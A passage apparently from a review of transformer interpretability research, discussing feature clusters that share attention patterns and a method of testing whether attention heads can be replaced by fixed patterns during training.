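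Jermyn and colleagues found clusters of features that support this view. Many of the features have almost the same combination of heads, and therefore almost the same attention pattern, but move different information. The clusters vary smoothly in size, with no clear division between patterns that move one kind of information and patterns that move many kinds.

*When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) describes a method that could test how much a head needs a flexible pattern. The method trains a model normally for a while, replaces the attention of selected heads with fixed patterns, and then resumes training, during which the value and output matrices can still change. If the model performs as well as before, a fixed pattern is sufficient, but the rest of the model may have adapted to the replacement. To learn what the original head did, we would have to fix its pattern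 without further training and measure the damage separately for each task that uses its output.
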